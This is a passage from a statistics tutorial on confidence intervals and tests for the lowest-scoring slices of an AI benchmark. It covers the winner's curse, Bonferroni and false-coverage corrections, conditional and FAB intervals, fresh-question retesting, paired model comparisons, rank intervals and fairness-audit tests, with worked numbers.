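The 40 intervals have their nominal coverage, and about 38 contain 80% in a typical run. The slice with the lowest score is the one most likely to be among the misses. Statisticians call this the winner's curse because they usually study the highest score rather than the lowest. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated equally good candidates and found that the ordinary 90% interval for the winner contained its true mean less than 1% of the time. When one candidate was far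 better than the rest, coverage was 89%, because that candidate nearly always won.

The next table gives the coverage of the interval for the lowest-scoring slice in three versions of the running example. In all three, the FAB and posterior intervals use a prior with a mean of 80% and a spread of 5 points.

| Actual true means | Direct | FAB | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 at 80% | 36% | 36% | 89% |
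| Normal, with a spread of 5 points | 71% | 94% | 95% |
| 39 at 80% and one at 60% | 92% | 93% | 14% |

In the second row the prior is correct, so the posterior interval already has 95% coverage among slices with the same score and needs no adjustment. Its coverage is still 95% when that score is the lowest of 40, because the other scores add no information about the slice once the prior is known. The FAB interval does nearly as well because it extends upward from a low score toward the pool mean.

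In the other rows, the prior is wrong. When all the slices are at 80%, the correct spread is zero, and a posterior interval based on that spread would always be right. Assuming a spread of 5 points shrinks the lowest score too little. The FAB interval is no better than the direct one here because both exclude the pool mean for the same scores. In the last row, the weak slice has the lowest score about 95% of the time, so selection matters little, and the posterior interval fails as it does for any outlier.

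Even with a correct prior, the posterior interval for the lowest-scoring slice has its stated coverage only on average over the slices that might score lowest. A slice with a true mean of 85% will rarely have the lowest score, but when it does, its posterior interval almost always misses the true mean. Hoff and Tokdar (2025) make the same point about posterior intervals in general in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*.

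### Widening the intervals

The simplest fix is to widen all 40 intervals so that, at least 95% of the time, every interval contains its true mean, including the one for the lowest score. The Bonferroni method does this by dividing the 5% error rate by the number of slices, so each interval may miss only 0.125% of the time. It works even if the slices share questions. The multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 3.23, which widens the intervals from plus or minus 9.8 points to plus or minus 16.1. Narrowing them back to 9.8 would take about 2.7 times as many questions in every slice.

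That is a high price for someone who wants to report only a few slices. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005), in *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters*, proposed controlling the *false coverage rate* instead. This is the expected share of the reported intervals that miss, counted as zero when nothing is reported. Yekutieli's *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) gives the rule for independent scores. Someone who reports R of m slices and wants a rate of at most q gives each one an interval with coverage

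1 − R × q / m.

For the five lowest of 40 slices and a rate of 5%, the confidence level is 99.4% and the intervals are plus or minus 13.7 points. The rule is the same as Bonferroni when one slice is reported, and it gives the ordinary direct intervals when all 40 are.

The guarantee is an average over the reported slices, so the interval for any one slice can miss more often than the average. If all the true means are 80%, the five reported intervals miss 2.5% of the time on average, which is within the limit. But nearly all the misses are on the lowest slice, whose interval misses 12% of the time. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) describes this pattern as typical, with too little coverage for the highest-ranked parameters and too much for the moderately ranked ones. A reader who cares mostly about the single worst slice is better off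 with Bonferroni.

These false-coverage intervals can also be wider than necessary. In a simulation in Efron's *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008), where 566 of 10,000 cases were selected, they were wider than Bayesian intervals built for the same purpose. But the Bayesian intervals use the distribution of true effects, which an evaluator with 40 slices knows only roughly.

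### Adjusting for which slice came last

Bonferroni intervals can also cover too rarely when the wrong candidate wins. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one candidate whose true mean was four standard errors above the rest. The 90% Bonferroni interval for the winner covered its true mean in 98% of all runs, but in only 81% of the runs where one of the other candidates won. They object that an analyst who picks the wrong candidate is then "wrong twice". They prefer *conditional coverage*, which requires, for each candidate, 95% coverage among the runs in which that candidate is selected.

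Whether someone needs this depends on their role. Hoff and Tokdar use the example of a county that tests its schools and singles out the worst. The superintendent may care only that the interval is usually right, whichever school comes last. A school's staff want to know how often the interval is right when their school is selected. A benchmark's publisher is much like the superintendent, and the team responsible for the Yoruba version is like the staff.

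Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey worked out an interval with conditional coverage in *Inference on Winners* (2024). For a slice that comes last, the method uses the fact that its score had to be below the next-lowest one. If x is the next-lowest score, the chance of a score of y or less becomes

Φ((y − θ)/SE) / Φ((x − θ)/SE),

and the interval contains every θ for which this lies between 2.5% and 97.5%.

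Suppose the lowest slice scores 65% and the next-lowest scores 75%. The interval for the lowest slice's true mean then runs from 55.2% to 76.9%, slightly longer than the direct interval. If the next-lowest scores 70% instead, the upper end rises to 84.7%. At 67%, the upper end is above 100%, so the interval gives no useful upper limit. In the running example, the two lowest scores are about 3 points apart on average, so very wide intervals would be common.

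Hoff and Tokdar prove that with normal scores, any interval with exactly 95% conditional coverage for all possible true means has infinite expected width. Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that it combines the conditional method with a very wide simultaneous interval, which limits the width of the result. For 40 slices with the usual settings, the limit is plus or minus 19.2 points. The hybrid gives up conditional coverage, and its 95% coverage holds only on average over which slice is selected. In the simulations of *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), its intervals were narrower on average than those from a method that widens intervals only as much as the plausible winners require.

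Conditional methods can have more power than Bonferroni when most slices are clearly fine. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that the conditional test rejects when the smallest p-value is less than α times the second smallest. Suppose a developer wants every slice to have a true mean of at least 70%, and the two lowest scores are 55% and 62%, with p-values of 0.00135 and 0.055. The first p-value is less than 5% of the second, so the conditional test rejects the hypothesis that the lowest slice meets the target. Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.00125 and narrowly fails to reject. If the second slice had scored 57%, the conditional test would not have rejected either.

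Hoff and Tokdar use shrinkage to estimate the other slices' true means, then use those estimates to approximate the interval they would compute if they knew the means. With 50 other groups whose spread was half a standard error, conditional coverage stayed close to 95% even for groups that would almost never be selected. With a spread of 1.4 standard errors, it fell to about 80% for the groups least likely to be selected, which was still far better than Bonferroni or the hybrid. Hoff and Tokdar's intervals were wider than those from either method.

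*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds some randomness to the selection. Slices with more extreme scores are more likely to be picked, but the most extreme one isn't certain to be. This keeps conditional coverage while avoiding the very long intervals of older conditional methods, which were about six times as long in the paper's first example. The user sets how much worse the selection may be on average. In the running example, a limit of 0.1 standard deviations means that the slice reported as worst scores, on average, at most 0.7 points above the actual lowest. The loss is small, but a publisher may find it awkward to explain why the table's "worst" slice isn't the one with the lowest score.

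### Selection-adjusted FAB intervals

Many evaluators pick out every slice below a cutoff rather than only the lowest one. With a cutoff of 70%, a slice with a true mean of 80% scores below the cutoff about 2% of the time. Its direct interval then always misses the true mean, because the interval includes 80% only if the slice scores at least 70.2%.

Woody, Padilla and Scott (2018), in *Optimal post-selection inference for sparse signals*, extend FAB to this situation. They replace the normal distribution of a score with its distribution given that the score passed the cutoff, then divide the 5% error between the two tails to make the interval as short as possible under a prior. They split the data into parts and estimate the prior for each part from the others. As with ordinary FAB, a bad prior affects only the interval's width. Among the slices that pass the cutoff, coverage is 95% for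 every true mean.

In simulations of 90% intervals, the FAB version was between 6% and 12% shorter than the standard selection-adjusted interval. On real data about pairs of neurons that fire together, it was 11% shorter on average, and 85% of the intervals were shorter. The simulations drew 2,000 cases at a time, so with only 40 benchmark slices the estimate of the prior would be worse and FAB would probably shorten the intervals less.

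The adjustment matters much more than this saving. With a cutoff of 70%, a slice that scores 60% gets a standard adjusted interval from 50.2% to 71.9%, close to the direct one. A slice that scores 68% gets an interval whose upper end is above 100%. The cutoff must also be fixed in advance. Woody and colleagues tried a cutoff that depended on the data and still found about 90% coverage, but had no proof for that case.

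### Fresh questions for the flagged slice

If the evaluator can write more questions, none of these methods is necessary. The evaluator can use the first round of scores to pick the slice, then score it again on 64 new questions, with an ordinary direct interval of plus or minus 9.8 points. The new score is independent of the selection, so coverage is 95% whichever slice was picked and however the evaluator picked it. The new average has to exclude the original score, which is low partly by chance.

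The first-round scores can still inform the prior for a FAB interval. The new score is independent of every first-round score, including the slice's own, so the prior can use all of them. For a slice that scored 65% in the first round, the prior would be centred on its shrunken score of 72.5%, and the FAB interval would be about 13% narrower than the direct one on average.

An evaluator who can't get new questions can hold back half of the existing ones. With 32 questions to pick the slice and 32 to measure it, the interval is plus or minus 13.9 points. This interval is narrower than the Bonferroni interval and has conditional coverage, but an evaluator using half the data to pick the slice will pick the wrong one more often. Bakshi and colleagues found the same drawback when they compared data splitting with their own method.

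Fresh questions seem the best choice for any slice that will affect a decision. Each flagged slice needs 64 of them, while narrowing every Bonferroni interval to the same width would take more than 4,000 questions.

### Comparing two slices

Checking whether two slices' intervals overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test of whether their scores differ. Two direct intervals of plus or minus 9.8 points are separate only if the scores differ by more than 19.6 points. But the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points, so a difference of 13.9 points is significant at the 5% level. If one slice scores 68% and another 84%, their intervals overlap between 74.2% and 77.8%, but the interval for their difference, 2.1 to 29.9 points, excludes zero. FAB and posterior intervals are no easier to compare by eye, because each is built for one slice's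 mean.

That calculation applies to two slices chosen in advance. A table of 40 slices contains 780 pairs, and if all the true means are equal, about 39 pairs will differ significantly. In that case, the highest and lowest scores will be 21.6 points apart on average, so non-overlapping intervals for that pair are weak evidence that the true means differ. A Bonferroni correction for all 780 pairs raises the difference required for significance to about 28 points.

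### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator should analyze the difference between their scores on each question, because this cancels out the difficulty that both models share. Wu and colleagues compared their Council with its rivals this way.

Suppose model A passes 54 of the 64 questions in a slice and model B passes 46. Treating the two scores as independent gives a difference of 12.5 points, plus or minus 14.2, which could easily be zero. But suppose the models agree on 54 questions, A alone passes nine of the others, and B alone passes one. The variance of the paired difference is

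(share of questions on which they disagree − difference²) / n = (10/64 − 0.125²) / 64,

which gives a standard error of 4.7 points and an interval from 3.3 to 21.7. With so few disagreements, an exact test is safer. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would happen 2% of the time, so the evidence still favors A.

The published scores alone, 84% and 72%, don't contain this information. A publisher who wants readers to compare models should release the results for each question, or at least the number of questions on which each pair of models disagreed. Comparing models on many slices still requires a correction for multiple comparisons, because a model that is no better overall will look significantly better or worse on about two of 40 slices.

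### Intervals for ranks

A slice's rank depends on every slice's true mean, so an interval for its score doesn't give an interval for its rank. A simple way to get one is to compare the slice with each of the others and count how many are clearly better and how many are clearly worse.

Ranking a slice named in advance takes 39 comparisons, and with a Bonferroni correction two slices must differ by 22.8 points before one is clearly better. If the slice scores 65%, only slices above 87.8% are clearly better, and the running example has about five of those. The slice could therefore rank anywhere from sixth to last. If the evaluator picked it because it had the lowest score, the correction has to cover all 780 pairs. Typically only one slice is then clearly better, so the lowest-scoring slice could rank as high as second. Sharper methods would narrow the range of possible ranks somewhat, but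 64 questions per slice are far too few to put 40 slices in order.

### Tests that flag or certify subgroups

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to fairness audits of algorithms. It tests whether a group's average result differs from a target, such as the overall average. The test measures how far the weights on the observations must move from equal to remove the disparity from the weighted data. With large samples, this distance follows a known distribution, so the test doesn't need to assume normality or use bootstrap resampling.

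To flag groups, they compute a p-value for each and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most kα/m, where k is its position and m is the number of groups, and flags every group up to and including that one. This keeps the *false flagging rate*, the expected share of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly, at or below α.

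In the running example, suppose three slices score 54%, 55% and 56%, and all the others score above 60%. The p-values for falling short of 70% are 0.0007, 0.0013 and 0.0026. The procedure's limits for the first three positions are 0.00125, 0.0025 and 0.00375, so it flags all three. Bonferroni flags only the first. For a safety team that will investigate every flagged slice, the extra detections are worth an occasional false alarm.

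Tang and colleagues prove this control for large samples and groups that don't overlap. Their coverage simulations start with 2,000 observations. With ten groups of about 200 each, the 95% regions had 94% coverage, compared with 91% for a faster approximation and 93% for the bootstrap. Slices of 64 or 16 questions are well below the sizes tested. The theorem also doesn't cover overlapping groups, such as men, people under 25 and men under 25, which many audits use.

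The certification half of the method is harder to recommend for benchmarks. Tang and colleagues certify a model as fair when the test finds no significant disparity, so a developer could earn a certificate by collecting less data. For example, if a model's true score on a slice is 10 points below the target, a test with 16 questions will miss the gap about 83% of the time.

A sounder certificate would require evidence that each slice meets a minimum. Claiming that all 40 slices are above 70% needs no correction for multiple tests, because the claim can be wrong only if a slice whose true mean is 70% or less passes its own test. But each slice would have to score at least 78.2%, and a model with a true mean of 80% on every slice would almost never reach that score on all 40.

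*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) adapts its test to small groups. It compares how often an algorithm gives favorable decisions inside and outside a group. If each side has at least 30 favorable and 30 unfavorable decisions, it uses a Wald test. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian interval with a flat prior and reports a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

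Their census data show why the switch is necessary. One group contained only two people, both with unfavorable predictions. The Wald interval for the group's disparity ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a sample of two, and the bootstrap gave the same result. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to 48.8 points.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how extreme a small group's results must be before the test can detect anything. If half of all decisions are unfavorable, a group of ten needs at least nine unfavorable ones. If 90% are unfavorable, a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavorable decisions. By the same calculation, if a model fails 20% of a benchmark's questions, a slice of 16 questions needs at least seven failures. Printing this limit beside each small slice would help readers avoid mistaking a lack of evidence for a good result.

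The test has two weaknesses when applied to a table of slices. A flat prior guarantees the right coverage only on average over all possible rates. The algorithm also tests each group at the 5% level without correcting for the number of groups. If each test had exactly a 5% error rate, the algorithm would report at least one violation 87% of the time with 40 independent groups and no real disparities.

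For pass/fail slices, exact binomial p-values avoid the first problem, and a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction addresses the second. Together they set a demanding standard for small slices. With 40 slices and a Bonferroni correction, we could conclude that a 16-question slice has a true mean below 70% only if the model passed four or fewer of the 16 questions.
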